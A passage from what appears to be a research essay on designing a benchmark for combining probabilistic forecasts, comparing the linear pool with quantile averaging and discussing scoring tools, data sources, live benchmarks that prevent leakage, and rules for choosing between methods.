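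*Tools for Scoring and Evaluating Hubverse Model Outputs* (Krystalli, Reich and colleagues) provides the CRPS and a kernel-smoothed log score for individual quantities, and the energy and variogram scores for joint samples. It lists no tail-weighted score, so a benchmark would have to add one.

A hub's forecast format can determine the combination method by accident. Shandross and colleagues explain that the default function in their software averages the numbers it receives, so it produces a quantile average from quantiles and a linear pool from CDF values. Their separate function for linear pools accepts samples but can only weight the models equally, so a test of fitted weights would need extra code.

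Older influenza forecasts could also help. Wadsworth and colleagues note that the CDC's influenza challenge collected probabilities for ranges of outcomes before it switched to quantiles in the 2021–22 season. The older format suits the linear pool, as do the ranges in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, while quantiles suit the quantile average.

Hubs provide forecasts from independently built models, but not 196 independent datasets, because states in the same epidemic have related errors. To get that breadth, researchers would have to rerun models on a large collection such as fev-bench and save samples. Not every model can supply samples. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two thirds of the pretrained models they surveyed produce only point forecasts or separate parameters for each date. Later versions of Chronos produce quantiles instead of sampled paths, and are faster and more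 accurate than the earlier ones.

Live benchmarks prevent leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. *Impermanent* (2026) does this, as does *TS-Arena* (2025), which covers 186 energy series and publishes an updated archive every quarter. When its paper appeared, TS-Arena did not yet evaluate probabilistic forecasts. If a model joins late, *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) scores it only on outcomes released after it joins. A combination benchmark would need the same rule for new methods, because a researcher who already knows the outcomes can tune a method to them even when the component forecasts are frozen.

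### Should anyone expect a single winner?

Shandross and colleagues conclude from research on infectious diseases that no combination method is always best, and there are theoretical reasons to expect the same in other fields. A benchmark that reported only an overall winner would therefore have limited use.

But the two averages could tie overall and still differ widely on individual datasets. Suppose the true relative difference in their performance has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8% across datasets. A forecaster who always knew which average to use would do about 3.2% better than one who always used the same one. Real forecasters would gain less, because they have to choose using past data. In the COVID-19 comparison, choosing whichever average had the better past score did worse than always using the pool.

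The benchmark should therefore test rules for choosing between the pool and the quantile average as separate methods. One candidate is Taylor and Meng's rule, which selects an average according to whether past combinations were too wide or too narrow. Researchers could set a rule's details on half of the datasets and test it on the other half. A useful rule would have to beat both always using the pool and always using the quantile average.

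The choice may also hardly matter under some conditions. To show this, organizers would have to state in advance how small a difference they would ignore. If that limit is 1% and the standard deviation of the difference across datasets is 10%, even an estimated difference of zero would need about 385 datasets for its 95% confidence interval to fit within the limit.
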